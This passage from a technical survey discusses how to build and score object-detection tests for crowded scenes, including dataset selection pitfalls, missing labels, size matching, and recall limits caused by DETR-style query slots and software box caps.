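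Within one family of detectors, AP and miss rate usually improve together, but by very different amounts. *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025) changes which candidates a detector trains on in dense areas. Adding this change and a density-based form of NMS to CrowdDet raised AP by 1.5 points and lowered the miss rate by 0.3 points. In FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors, the training change alone also raised AP by 1.5 points, but it lowered the miss rate by 9.5 points.

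The 2026 papers do not report a higher AP on the same scale. Wu and colleagues use the stricter version, and Zhou and Jia tested visible-body boxes on a small part of the set, where their best AP was about 80%. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) aims instead for a small detector, with only 2.5 million parameters, about a fourteenth as many as Huang, Ma and colleagues' model. It reaches 80.9% AP at an IoU of 0.5 and a recall of 71.3%, so it will probably miss more than a quarter of the people in scenes like these.

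## Crowded tests selected from existing image collections

Few research groups can afford to collect and label new photographs, as Shao and colleagues did for CrowdHuman. It is cheaper to test a detector on the most crowded images from an existing labelled collection. If the detector was not trained on those images, the test also shows whether its results hold outside the dataset it was trained on.

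Selecting a crowded test from an existing collection takes more than sorting images by their number of labels. The collection's classes may not match the detector's, and some of its images may come from the detector's training data. Annotators may have left the crowded parts of an image unlabelled. Objects in crowded images also tend to be smaller, which makes them harder to find even when nothing overlaps them.

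### Matching the classes

*Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) presents a large companion set to COCO built from Open Images, Google's collection of several million photographs. The selection procedure shows how easily crowded scenes can be excluded, although the set was not intended as a crowd test.

Borji first paired COCO's class names with those in Open Images. Some COCO classes have several counterparts. "Cow" covers cattle and bulls, and "sports ball" covers seven kinds of ball. Other pairs match only loosely. For example, he paired COCO's "dining table" with Open Images' broader class "table", so a detector that has learned to report only dining tables may appear to miss a side table. He also shrank the images so that the longer side was 640 pixels, as in COCO.

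He then left out people, cars and chairs, the three most frequent classes in COCO, to keep the set balanced and the cost of training down. According to a footnote, he discarded every image that contained even one object from these classes. That removes street markets, car parks and railway platforms. The remaining 18,299 validation images have 41,893 boxes, or 2.3 per image, compared with about seven per image in COCO's training set. For a crowd test, it would be better to keep such images and leave the unwanted classes out of the scoring.

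Borji's class table also leaves out the Open Images classes for men, women, boys and girls, and lists only "person". A crowd test that used the same table would treat many people as unlabelled. Some images of people may also have passed Borji's filter because the people in them were labelled "woman" or "man".

Borji tested two detectors, EfficientDet and DetectoRS, both trained on COCO. On COCO, their errors divided fairly evenly between misplaced boxes, wrong classes, missed objects and background mistaken for an object. On the new images, background errors far outnumbered the rest. Borji attributes this to the change in the kind of image. Missing labels may also contribute, because a correct box on an unlabelled object counts as a background error. His error totals do not separate the two causes.

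### Removing training images and near-duplicates

A test built from existing photographs can include images that a detector was trained on. *MINER* (Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues, 2026) describes *ROCS*, a collection of cluttered scenes selected from existing photographs, some of them from COCO's 2014 validation set. That set has about 40,500 images, but COCO's organisers moved some 35,500 of them into the training set in 2017. *MINER* uses ROCS to test image search, not object detection. Someone who used its COCO images to test a detector trained on the 2017 set should expect about seven in eight to be training images.

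LVIS, which relabels COCO's photographs with 1,203 classes, has a similar problem. Its validation set includes photographs from COCO's 2017 training set, so researchers often use a smaller version without them.

Matching file names or image numbers can catch exact copies but not near-duplicates. COCO and Open Images took their photographs from Flickr, where people often post several shots of the same scene. Finding such pairs requires comparing the images themselves, for example with a compact fingerprint that changes little when someone crops or resizes a photograph.

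Video makes the problem worse because neighbouring frames are almost identical. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested person detectors for search-and-rescue drones on two datasets, HERIDAL and SARD. Their copy of SARD had 5,755 images, although its documentation lists only 1,981 source frames. They put all images that shared part of a file name into the same split and checked that no such group appeared in both training and test data. Neighbouring frames with unrelated file names could still be split between training and test data.

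### Filtering by count or by overlap

The most direct way to find crowded images is to count the objects people have already labelled. Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) made two dense tests this way in *Falcon Perception-HD*. Each query pairs one image with one class name, such as a photograph of a fruit stall with the word "orange". COCO-dense keeps the 1,974 queries from COCO's 2017 validation set that have at least five objects of the named class. LVIS-dense keeps 882 queries that have more than 25.

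These thresholds select very different scenes. A photo of five oranges in a bowl qualifies for COCO-dense, so the set includes moderately full images as well as crowded ones. LVIS-dense images are closer to what most people would call crowded.

Chaybouti and colleagues report results for SAM 3, a model that outlines every object matching a given word or phrase. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 43.5 on COCO-dense and 31.5 on LVIS-dense. LVIS also has 15 times as many classes, many of them rare, so the 12-point difference does not measure the effect of density. Isolating that effect would require comparing sparse and dense queries within the same dataset.

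To build ROCS, Alquwayfili and colleagues ranked the images in COCO's 2014 validation set and in Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, by the total number of objects of all classes and kept the top 10%. This raised the average number of objects per image about fourfold. A percentage cutoff adapts to the source collection, but the most crowded tenth of a sparse collection may still be fairly sparse.

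The right filter depends on which failure one wants to test. NMS usually runs separately for each class, so an image of a desk covered with 30 objects of different classes barely tests it. A filter for NMS failures should count pairs of objects of the same class whose boxes overlap above a set IoU. The total number of objects is more useful for testing detectors whose query slots are shared by all classes, and sequential detectors that list every object in the image.

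In many collections, few images pass a strict filter. If 50 photographs contain 200 people each, the test has 10,000 labels but only 50 scenes, and people in the same scene share the same light, camera and distance. One should therefore resample whole images to estimate uncertainty. Vinaykumar and Kamasani do this 1,000 times for each score.

### When a detector selects the test

Most photographs have no bounding boxes, and counting objects by hand takes time, but a detector can estimate the count. For ROCS, Alquwayfili and colleagues gave SAM 3 the names of COCO's 80 classes, with six reworded to avoid confusion, and ranked the images by the number of objects SAM 3 found.

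This makes the test circular if its purpose is to measure detectors, because the selection removes the kind of crowd the counting model handles badly. Suppose two photographs each show 100 people, one in daylight and one at dusk. The model finds 90 people in the first and 20 in the second, and the cutoff is 50. Only the daylight photograph enters the test, so the model's recall is 90% on the test but 55% over both photographs.

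Other detectors' scores also rise, to the extent that they fail on the same images. A detector that works well at dusk doesn't score higher for it, because no dusk crowds remain in the test. Overcounting also affects the selection. If the counting model reports each of 20 people three times, a fairly sparse photograph passes as a crowd of 60.

ROCS gives some idea of how reliable such labels are. After ranking the images, Alquwayfili and colleagues looked for classes that SAM 3 had found exactly once in an image and discarded any object whose outline covered more than 5% of the image. A language model that accepts images then wrote a caption naming one of the remaining objects. One researcher checked 200 randomly chosen captions and found the named object in 82% of the images.

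The 18% error rate probably overstates how often SAM 3 is wrong in general. A class that appears only once is more likely to be a mistake than one with 30 examples, and the objects were small, with a median box covering 0.65% of the image. The check also did not cover the counts used for the ranking or crowded images that fell below the cutoff.

This does not invalidate ROCS for its own purpose, because it tests models that search for images, not models that count objects. But using the same selection to compare SAM 3 with other detectors would be circular.

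Test builders can reduce the problem by selecting images with information that does not come from a detector, such as the search phrases behind CrowdHuman or the human labels in COCO-dense. They can also run several different detectors with low confidence thresholds, keep every image that any of them flags as crowded, and have people count the objects. People should do the same for a random sample of the rejected images. If 3 of 100 sampled images are crowded and the selection rejected 9,000, the test is probably missing about 270 crowded images.

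### Group labels and missing labels

The images that pass the filter often have incomplete labels. COCO's annotators individually outlined roughly 10 to 15 objects of a class and, if many more remained, covered the rest with a single region marked as a crowd. In Open Images, annotators could draw one group box around more than five objects of a class that touched and heavily occluded one another.

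Take a photograph of 60 people in which the annotators labelled only 15. One detector finds 45 real people, including those 15, and makes no mistakes. Another finds only the 15 labelled people. Their scores depend on what happens to the unlabelled part of the image:

| Scoring | Finds 45 people | Finds only the 15 labelled people |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on unlabelled people count as errors | precision 33%, recall 100% | precision 100%, recall 100% |
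| An ignore region covers the unlabelled people | precision 100%, recall 100% | precision 100%, recall 100% |
| All 60 people have labels | precision 100%, recall 75% | precision 100%, recall 25% |

If the unlabelled people count as background, the better detector gets the worse score because 30 of its 45 correct boxes become false positives. An ignore region removes this unfair penalty, but both detectors then appear to find everyone, although one misses 15 people and the other 45. COCO's standard scoring treats its crowd regions as ignore regions.

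Open Images' group boxes can distort the results even more if a researcher treats them as ordinary labels. If a group box surrounds 30 sheep, a detector that finds every sheep separately gets 30 false positives and one missed object, because none of its small boxes overlaps the large one enough. A detector that draws a single box around the flock gets a true positive, even though merging objects is one of the errors the test should expose.

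Borji describes no step for removing group boxes from his Open Images selection. He also drew group boxes himself in a second test set, which uses photographs of household objects from the ObjectNet collection. When several objects of the same class were close together, such as chairs around a table, he tried to include them all in one box. This is reasonable for a set with one labelled object per image, but it makes those images unsuitable for testing whether a detector can separate neighbours.

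It is better to complete the labels for a crowd test. The work is manageable because annotators only have to label the selected images, and a model can prepare a first draft. Chaybouti and colleagues did this for 2,500 dense images, mainly to train their new detector. An earlier model drew the outlines, and annotators then removed duplicates and fragments, split outlines that covered several objects, and added objects the model had missed.

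Drafting labels with a model brings back some of the circularity. Annotators can easily see a wrong outline, but they may not notice a distant person who has no outline. If that person stays unlabelled, the drafting model is not penalised for missing them, while another detector that finds them is given a false positive. Labelling some images from scratch would show how often this happens.

### Matching the sparse images for object size

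A low score on crowded images can be attributed to crowding only after comparison with the score on suitable sparse images. In one underwater collection, detectors score higher on the crowded images than on the sparse ones. The comparison also has to account for object size, because in a photograph of 100 people, most of them are usually small.

Suppose a detector finds 50% of small people and 90% of large ones, regardless of how many others are nearby. Suppose also that 80% of the people in the dense images are small, compared with 20% in the sparse images. The detector's recall is then 58% on the dense images and 82% on the sparse ones, and the 24-point gap comes entirely from size.

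One way to correct for this is to sort the objects into size bands and give each band in the sparse images the weight it has in the dense images:

size-matched sparse recall = Σ w(b) × r(b)

Here w(b) is the share of dense-image objects in size band b, and r(b) is recall for that band in the sparse images. In the example, the result is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, and the apparent effect of crowding disappears. Object sizes should be those in the resized image that the detector receives. Precision needs a further rule because a false positive has no labelled object to measure. The usual rule is to assign it to a size band by the size of its predicted box.

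Borji's results show the same effect in real data. This is EfficientDet's AP on COCO and on his Open Images selection:

| Objects | COCO | Borji's selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35.7 | 9.0 | −26.7 |
| Medium | 55.8 | 23.6 | −32.2 |
| Large | 64.8 | 51.5 | −13.3 |
| All | 51.2 | 44.0 | −7.2 |

The overall score falls by much less than the score in any size group, probably because large objects make up more of the new set, although AP is not an exact average of the three groups. The bottom row alone therefore understates how much harder the new images are. Crowd tests usually have the opposite bias, because the new images have more small objects. The paper's overall AP for the second detector, DetectoRS, can't be used for this comparison because it is higher than the AP at an IoU of 0.5, which is impossible.

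People's size relative to the disturbance also affects detection. Vinaykumar and Kamasani added artificial motion blur to their drone images and scaled its length to the image size. The strongest blur was 100 pixels long in HERIDAL's large images and 16 pixels long in SARD's small ones, although most people in both sets had boxes between 32 and 96 pixels across. With this blur, the three detectors found at most 0.3% of people in HERIDAL but 33 to 48% in SARD. The researchers warn against attributing this difference to the greater altitude of HERIDAL's photographs, because the blur there was several times longer relative to the people.

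### Overlap and image noise

A recent study appears to show that overlap hardly matters. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, examined six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which accept class names as text instead of having a fixed list. They degraded COCO images by shrinking them and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail, and measured how much of its original score each detector kept:

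relative robustness = score on degraded images / score on clean images

Detectors kept more of their score on large objects than on small ones. They were most robust on images with one object. Robustness began to fall above three objects per image and levelled off at around ten. How much the objects overlapped made almost no difference, which Pathak and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

This finding does not show that detectors handle overlap well, because relative robustness measures only the share of its clean-image score that a detector keeps under noise. Suppose a detector scores 60 on separate objects and 20 on overlapping ones, and noise reduces these scores to 36 and 12. Its relative robustness is 0.6 in both cases, but its score on overlapping objects is still a third of its score on separate ones. If NMS already deletes a person's box in the clean image, noise cannot make it delete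 the box again. Unlike this finding, the CrowdHuman results concern failures in ordinary photographs.

COCO also limits what the experiment can show about crowds. Its images contain very few pairs of heavily overlapping people. Pathak and colleagues note that their results become erratic above 25 objects per image, probably because so few images contain that many.

Images with many objects tend to have smaller ones, so the effect of object count may partly be an effect of size. The published comparison does not separate the two. The same problem affects the comparison with ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller datasets on which the detectors kept about 60% of their score, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. ODinW-13 has a smaller share of very small objects than COCO (about 10% against 42%) and a larger share of images with only one object (half against 12%). Pathak and colleagues reasonably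 conclude that such a dataset can make detectors look more robust than they are.

In some of the degraded images shown, one detector, FIBER-B, finds three or four heavily overlapping objects but puts a single large box around a bigger group. These are selected examples, so they do not establish how often merging happens. If the annotations contain an uncorrected group box, this error could be counted as a success.

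### Separating crowd performance from general performance

Even with matched images, a detector may score higher on the dense set only because it is better overall. Researchers who study other changes in images address this problem with a measure called effective robustness. Mao, Chen and colleagues applied it to detectors in *COCO-O*, a 2023 test.

COCO-O contains 6,782 images with objects from COCO's 80 classes in six unusual settings: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Mao and colleagues found the images through web searches. Searches with one class name, such as "cartoon + dog", mostly returned images of a single centred object, so they added more class names to get fuller scenes. The final set still has only about four labelled objects per image and roughly 5% more single-object images than COCO. It tests how detectors handle changes of style and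 weather, and does not directly test how they handle crowds.

The measure starts from the observation that detectors with a higher AP on COCO usually have a higher AP on the unusual images too. Mao and colleagues fitted a line to 11 well-known detectors and found a slope of 0.45. Effective robustness is the distance above or below that line:

effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

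A standard Faster R-CNN scores 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O. The line predicts 16.8 on COCO-O, so the detector's effective robustness is about −0.4. DETR scores 42.0 on COCO and 17.1 on COCO-O, where the line predicts 18.9. Its effective robustness is therefore −1.8, lower than Faster R-CNN's even though its COCO-O score is slightly higher. Faster R-CNN with a newer backbone scores 45.6 on COCO and 24.9 on COCO-O, and the latter is more than four points above the prediction.

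A crowd test could use the same idea by predicting each detector's dense score from its score on size-matched sparse images. The slope of 0.45 would not apply, so researchers would have to fit a new line to a range of ordinary detectors. A detector above that line would have an advantage specific to crowds. CrowdDet may be one, since it gained far more on CrowdHuman than on COCO, but confirming that would require the fitted line.

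### Fixing thresholds before the test

The confidence threshold and the NMS limit also affect the comparison. Choosing the best settings separately for sparse and dense images can make the effect of crowding look smaller than it would be in use, because a station camera, for example, has no labels for choosing the best settings for each new crowd.

AegisBench tests image degradation rather than crowding, but its method for setting confidence thresholds could also be used in crowded tests. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose one threshold for each detector on each dataset, using clean validation images, and kept it for all 28 versions of the test images. They argue that rescue teams have to commit to a threshold before a flight. Retuning it for each condition would give best-case results that teams could not get in the field, and could make a detector appear robust only because its threshold had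 been adjusted more.

A fixed threshold doesn't have to be the same for every detector. On HERIDAL, the best threshold on clean images was 0.99 for Faster R-CNN and 0.45 for the one-stage detector YOLOv11, because the two produce scores on different scales. Using 0.5 for both would put one at a disadvantage.

Keeping thresholds fixed also exposes false alarms that retuning might hide. When simulated glare from water covered the SARD images, Faster R-CNN's false positives rose from 33 to 655 and its precision fell from 97% to 51%. A stricter threshold chosen afterwards might have removed many of these false positives, along with some correct detections of people, but an operator would not have known in advance to use it.

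A fixed threshold can exaggerate a failure. A detector may still find the right objects but give them slightly lower scores, so that recall collapses even though a slightly lower threshold would restore it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore also report AP, which covers the whole range of thresholds. In mild simulated darkness, the detector RT-DETR found nobody in HERIDAL at its fixed threshold. Its AP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 83.5% to 0.1%, so changing the threshold would not have fixed the failure.

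The same rule applies to the NMS limit in a crowd test. If a detector estimates density from the image and adjusts the limit itself, as Adaptive-NMS does, the adjustment is part of the detector and belongs in the test. A researcher who raises the limit after seeing which images are crowded gives the detector information it would not have in use.

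## Detectors with a fixed number of outputs, from copied images to aerial traffic

The number of query slots is another setting that developers choose before a detector meets a crowd. Carion and colleagues gave DETR 100 slots, which is enough for every image in COCO's training set. If a detector has N slots and an image contains n objects, the ceiling on recall is

recall ≤ min(1, N / n)

A detector with 100 output slots can find at most half of 200 people. Tests with copied images and aerial photographs show that a detector can also fail when an image contains far fewer objects than the detector has slots, and that an average score can hide the images in which it runs out of slots.

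### How matching trains the slots

To pair its N slots with the labelled objects, DETR first pads the list of labels with "no object" entries until the list also has N entries. It then calculates a cost for pairing each object i with each slot j:

cost(i, j) = −pⱼ(cᵢ) + L_box(bᵢ, b̂ⱼ)

Here pⱼ(cᵢ) is the probability that slot j gives to the object's correct class. L_box measures how badly the slot's box b̂ⱼ fits the labelled box bᵢ, combining the differences between their coordinates with a measure based on IoU. Pairing any slot with "no object" has zero cost. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.

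The lowest total can require a pairing that looks wrong for a single object. Suppose two slots both produce boxes near A and B, the two people walking together in the street image:

| | Cost for A | Cost for B |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Slot 2 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

Slot 1 fits A best, but pairing them first leaves slot 2 with B, for a total of −1.0. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs slot 1 with B and slot 2 with A, for a lower total of −1.5, and both people get a slot that fits them fairly well.

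Training then raises the probability of each slot's assigned label and improves the boxes of the slots paired with real objects. An average COCO image leaves 93 slots empty, so "no object" would otherwise dominate the training signal. Carion and colleagues cut the weight of the empty slots by a factor of ten, which roughly balances them with the filled ones.

Carion and colleagues found that the slots specialise. They plotted every box that 20 of the slots produced on COCO's validation images. Each slot tended to produce boxes of certain sizes in certain areas of the image, although almost all of them could also produce a box covering most of the image. A slot that mostly detects small objects at the lower left may not help much with a crowd at the upper right.

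### The grid of 100 copies

To see what happens near the slot limit, Carion and colleagues repeated a square picture of one object on a 10 by 10 grid, then masked random cells to produce images with fewer copies. Every copy stayed the same size however many were visible, so differences in object size cannot explain the results. They repeated the experiment 100 times with different masks and tried several object classes.

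DETR found every copy when up to 50 were visible. Beyond that it began to miss some, and with all 100 visible it found only 30 on average. The results were similar across classes.

The slot limit cannot explain this result by itself. With 100 slots and 100 copies, the model could have found every copy, but it found 30%. It also found about 20 fewer objects in the full grid than in a half-full one, whereas a shortage of slots alone would make the number of detections level off.

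The masks were random, and DETR found all 50 copies in the half-full grids, so almost every cell seems to have had a slot that could cover it. The difficulty arises when all the cells are full at once.

Training may explain the decline. No COCO training image has more than 63 labelled objects, so for every image, at least 37 of the 100 slots were trained to output "no object". Detecting every object in the full grid requires all 100 slots to output an object, which never happened in training. The decline begins somewhere between 50 and 100 objects, as expected if this explanation is right, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

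Carion and colleagues also caution that the test cannot separate the effect of the unusual image from the effect of the number of objects. The full grid of identical pictures looks nothing like a COCO photograph, and few COCO images contain many objects of one class and little else. Because detection is nearly perfect up to 50 objects, they conclude that the slots have not become too closely tied to the classes and positions in COCO. That is reasonable for 50 objects, but it does not predict how DETR would handle a real photograph of 100 people.

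In a more encouraging test from the same paper, Carion and colleagues made a synthetic image with 24 giraffes. DETR found them all, although no image in COCO's training set has more than 13. This suggests that slots do not specialise in one class, since a detector with only a dozen slots for giraffes would have missed half of them.

The two tests are consistent. Twenty-four giraffes are more than any training image contains, but far fewer than the 63 objects of all classes in the fullest training image, and within the range where DETR found every copy in the grid. The giraffe result comes from a single edited image, so it shows that DETR can detect more objects of one class than it saw in any training image, but not how reliably it does so.

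### Aerial images with hundreds of objects

Real aerial photographs can contain more objects than a detector has slots. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dome-DETR* that some images in AI-TOD-v2, a collection of aerial images with objects only a few pixels across, contain more than 1,500 objects. Even Deformable DETR normally has only 300 slots. Hu and colleagues' detector, Dome-DETR, varies the number of slots from image to image.

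*Dynamic Query as Budgeting for Tiny Object Detection* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests how much that flexibility contributes. The test needed no retraining because Dome-DETR works in two stages. Its encoder, which processes the whole image, first scores a large number of candidate objects. The decoder, which produces the final boxes, then turns a selection of these into query slots. Zhang and colleagues trained one large Dome-DETR on each dataset, then replaced its adaptive selection with the K highest-scoring candidates. The learned weights stayed the same, so any difference in AP comes from the selection of slots.

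They used AI-TOD-v2 and VisDrone, a collection of photographs taken from drones:

| Slots per image | AP on AI-TOD-v2 | AP on VisDrone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.7 | 27.0 |
| 300 | 34.6 | 29.1 |
| 400 | not tested | 29.3 |
| 600 | 35.0 | 29.4 |
| 900 | 35.1 | not tested |
| 1,200 | not tested | 29.5 |
| 1,500 | 35.1 | not tested |
| Adaptive, averaging 630 and 388 | 35.1 | 29.3 |

These scores suggest that 600 slots are sufficient for AI-TOD-v2. But the average test image there has only 27 objects, and very few images can reveal a shortage of slots. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the images with more than 600 objects separately:

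| AI-TOD-v2 images | Number of images | Objects per image | AP, 600 slots | AP, 1,500 slots | AP, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 600 objects | 13,992 | 25 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| More than 600 objects | 26 | 950 | 23.4 | 29.9 | 29.9 |

Limiting the detector to 600 slots lowered its score by 6.5 points on the 26 images with the most objects. The adaptive method used an average of 1,326 slots on these images, and a fixed 1,500 slots worked equally well. The 26 images contain 6.6% of all labelled objects but make up 0.19% of the test set, so the loss on them lowers the overall score by only 0.1 points.

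The recall ceiling shows how severe the shortage is. Every one of the 26 images has more than 600 objects, so a detector with 600 slots can report at most 600 in each:

maximum recall = (26 × 600) / 24,692 = 15,600 / 24,692 ≈ 63%

Even with perfect boxes, the detector would miss at least 9,092 objects. AP fell by a smaller proportion, about 22%, from 29.9 to 23.4. One reason is that the detector misses some objects even with 1,500 slots. Another is that the additional slots start from the lowest-scoring candidates, which are less likely to become correct boxes.

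Even with 1,500 slots, AP on the 26 full images was five points below AP on the rest. Smaller objects, closer spacing and a different mix of classes could all contribute to the remaining gap.

On VisDrone, the gap between the fixed-slot detector and the adaptive method nearly disappears. Zhang and colleagues set the boundary for the dense group at 300 objects, which put seven of the 1,610 test images in it. With 400 fixed slots, the detector scored 34.5 on those seven images, against 34.6 for the adaptive method, and both scored 29.1 on the rest.

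This is because only one VisDrone test image has more than 400 objects, and it has 461. A limit of 400 can therefore exclude at most 61 of the 2,514 objects in the dense group, so recall can still reach about 98%. AP was also more than five points higher on the dense images than on the others, so having many objects does not by itself make an image difficult.

Seven and 26 images are small samples, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the scores depend on which images are included. Scores also vary between training runs. When they trained Dome-DETR three times from different random starting points, its AP on the 26 images ranged from 27.2 to 29.9. The 6.5-point loss with 600 slots is more reliable than a comparison between two separately trained detectors, because it comes from the same trained model on the same images.

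A detector with a higher overall score can even do worse in crowded scenes. Zhang and colleagues trained three sizes of D-FINE, another descendant of DETR, with 600 slots each. As model size increased, overall AP rose from 32.1 to 34.3 to 35.2, but AP on the 26 images with the most objects fell from 27.0 to 23.4 to 22.0. A larger model clearly did not make up for the missing slots, though given the variation between training runs, these results don't prove that larger models are worse in crowds.

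### Choosing the number of slots for each image

Adaptive detectors estimate how crowded an image is and use that estimate to set the number of candidates to process. The simplest designs choose this number from a short list. DQ-DETR, from 2024, predicts a density map and uses it to choose 300, 500, 900 or 1,500. In *LEVIRDet*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for satellite and aerial images that chooses 300, 600 or 800. They train its selector with a target based on the number of objects, their density, their average size and the share of small ones.

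Choosing too few slots creates a new ceiling on recall. If the selector picks 300 slots for an image with 500 objects, the detector can find at most 60% of them. Even the maximum of 800 slots would be fewer than the average number of objects in AI-TOD-v2's 26 fullest images.

Dome-DETR, by Hu and colleagues, uses a more elaborate procedure. It guarantees slots to a minimum number of the highest-scoring candidates. It discards other candidates outside the areas its density map marks as occupied, then removes overlapping ones with a form of NMS whose limit varies. Training adds a penalty when the map underestimates density, to reduce missed objects in crowds.

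Zhang and colleagues switched these steps off one at a time. Removing either the density filter or the overlap filter left AP unchanged, as long as the top candidates kept their guaranteed slots. Without that guarantee, the density filter discarded good candidates and AP on AI-TOD-v2 fell by more than two points. They also trained D-FINE with slots chosen to be spatially distinct, and again with the highest-scoring candidates. The two versions had identical overall AP on each dataset. The researchers conclude that adaptive detectors gain mainly from having enough slots and much less from how those slots are chosen.

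Their own detector, BUTR, therefore keeps the usual ranking and calculates only the number of slots:

K = γ Σ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the encoder's highest class score for candidate i, and γ is a safety factor, normally 2. Suppose an image has 50 candidates that score 0.8 and 2,000 background candidates that score 0.05. The sum is 40 + 100 = 140, so K is 280. If 500 candidates score 0.8, with the same background, the sum is 500 and K is 1,000. In the main experiments on AI-TOD-v2, BUTR also had a minimum of 300 slots and a maximum of 1,500.

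The sum has to rise with the number of objects but doesn't have to equal it. Its correlation with the true count was 0.94 on AI-TOD-v2 and 0.82 on VisDrone. The largest version of BUTR averaged 316 slots per image on AI-TOD-v2, so most images must have been at or near the minimum. It scored 35.7 AP overall, compared with 35.2 for the largest D-FINE with 600 slots. On the 26 fullest images it averaged 29.5 over three random starting points, compared with 28.2 for Dome-DETR.

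The method could allocate too few slots to a dense crowd in poor light, such as at dusk. If bad light halves every score, the candidates stay in the same order but K also halves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the scale of the scores can affect the allocation.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LIG-DETR*, use a rule that avoids this particular problem. They rank the candidates and take the smallest number whose scores add up to a fixed share of the total:

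K = the smallest k for which (s₁ + … + s_k) / (s₁ + … + s_M) ≥ ρ

M is the size of the candidate pool and ρ is the chosen share. Halving all the scores leaves the ratio unchanged. But the rule can allocate many slots to an unclear image that has few objects and many similar low scores. In effect, K measures how widely the detector's confidence is spread, which can reflect uncertainty as well as the number of objects.

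### What extra slots cost

Using fewer slots can save a detector very little time. Cao, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *DS-Det*, timed a detector that can process any number of slots. On one graphics card, an image took 62.0 milliseconds with 10 slots, 62.5 with 900 and 64.6 with 1,800. Most of that time passed before the decoder started, because the backbone and encoder took about 46 milliseconds regardless of the number of slots.

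Adapting the number of slots also takes time. On AI-TOD-v2, BUTR used about half as many slots as D-FINE, but its largest version took 20.9 milliseconds per image, compared with 20.3 for D-FINE and 33.3 for Dome-DETR. When Zhang and colleagues added their slot calculation to an existing D-FINE model for COCO, the average number of slots fell from 300 to 253, but processing time rose from 7.9 to 8.8 milliseconds. In their software, the processor has to calculate the number of slots and read it back before it can start the decoder, and this delay was longer than the time saved by using fewer slots.

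Given these timings, a large fixed number of slots looks like the safest option for many crowded scenes. On AI-TOD-v2, increasing the number of slots from 600 to 1,500 did not lower AP on sparse images. The extra slots could still add low-scoring false positives, which matter more at a low confidence threshold.

Memory and computation limit how many slots a detector can use. In a standard decoder each slot exchanges information with every other slot, so ten times as many slots means a hundred times as many pairs. Cao and colleagues say that training with 20,000 slots would need a prohibitive amount of memory. More slots also mean more computation for any later model that has to process each one. In a system that sends each slot to a language model to name the object, they calculate that going from 900 slots to 200 cuts the language model's work from 10.1 trillion arithmetic operations to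 2.3 trillion.

A detector may also benefit from having many more slots than objects. Zhang and colleagues tested how well D-FINE found individual grains in cropped close-up images of sorghum plants. Its AP rose from 57.0 with 400 slots to 57.7 with 1,100. The recall ceiling cannot explain much of that gain, because 99% of the images had no more than about 360 grains. The extra slots may give the detector more than one chance to place a good box on each grain, but the difference is small enough that it could also come from variation between training runs.

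### When the slots are sufficient but scores still fall

Cao and colleagues divided COCO's validation images by the number of labelled objects. They compared DINO, a descendant of DETR with 900 slots, with their own DS-Det. DS-Det turns every candidate that scores above a low threshold into a slot, so fuller images get more slots, up to 900. These are some of the groups:

| Objects in the image | Images | Average slots in DS-Det | AP, DINO | AP, DS-Det |
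|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2,769 | 65 | 60.6 | 61.5 |
| 11–15 | 556 | 312 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| 21–25 | 170 | 538 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| 31–35 | 29 | 700 | 40.9 | 42.3 |
| 41–45 | 9 | 872 | 37.1 | 39.1 |
| 46 or more | 5 | 900 | 36.0 | 39.3 |

AP falls by more than 20 points for both detectors between the emptiest and the fullest images. A shortage of slots cannot be the cause, because DINO has 900 slots and the fullest group averages 55 objects per image. Much of the fall has already occurred in images with 11 to 15 objects. Part of the fall may come from object size, which the comparison does not correct for.

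DS-Det's results are promising but rest on too few images to establish an advantage in crowds. Cao and colleagues conclude that its advantage becomes clearer as images get fuller. However, its leads of 2.0 and 3.3 points in the two groups with the most objects come from only 14 images in total. On the 253 images with 21 to 30 objects, the two detectors tie.

Their test on WiderPerson, a collection of photographs with many pedestrians, has a larger dense group. It contains 321 images with 30 or more people and 679 with fewer. These are the results with a standard ResNet-50 backbone:

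| | DINO, under 30 people | DINO, 30 or more | DS-Det, under 30 people | DS-Det, 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| AP | 95.8% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 89.7% |
| Log-average miss rate | 26.7% | 57.2% | 27.5% | 55.1% |

Recall barely falls in the crowded images, so the detector's full output includes a box for almost every person. But AP drops by about seven points and the miss rate roughly doubles. The detector must be giving many correct boxes low scores, many wrong boxes high scores, or both, and more slots would not fix this. The miss rate also exaggerates the contrast because it is measured at a fixed number of false positives per image.

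### Limits in scoring code and other software

Even a detector with enough slots can lose boxes before they are evaluated or used. COCO's standard evaluation code counts only the 100 highest-scoring boxes of each class in an image. This limit rarely matters for COCO itself, but in an image with 300 people it limits recall for the "person" class to 33%. A limit of 100 boxes per image would restrict recall to about 11% on AI-TOD-v2's 26 fullest images, even for a detector with 1,500 slots. AI-TOD-v2's own evaluation code allows 1,500 boxes, and VisDrone's allows 500.

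Detection software often sets a second limit on the number of boxes returned. The widely used libraries Detectron2 and Torchvision return at most 100 boxes per image by default in their standard Faster R-CNN models, and Ultralytics' YOLO software returns at most 300. These limits apply to all classes together and affect even detectors without query slots. A user who counts a crowd of 500 with the default settings could get a count of exactly 100 or 300 and mistake the software's limit for a failure of the detector.

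Users can raise these limits without retraining, whereas the original DETR learns a fixed set of 100 slots. One should therefore check whether many images return the same round number of detections before blaming the model. A test of dense images should report the number of slots and the number of boxes that the scoring code accepts. Sequential detectors have no slots, but they still need a limit on output length.

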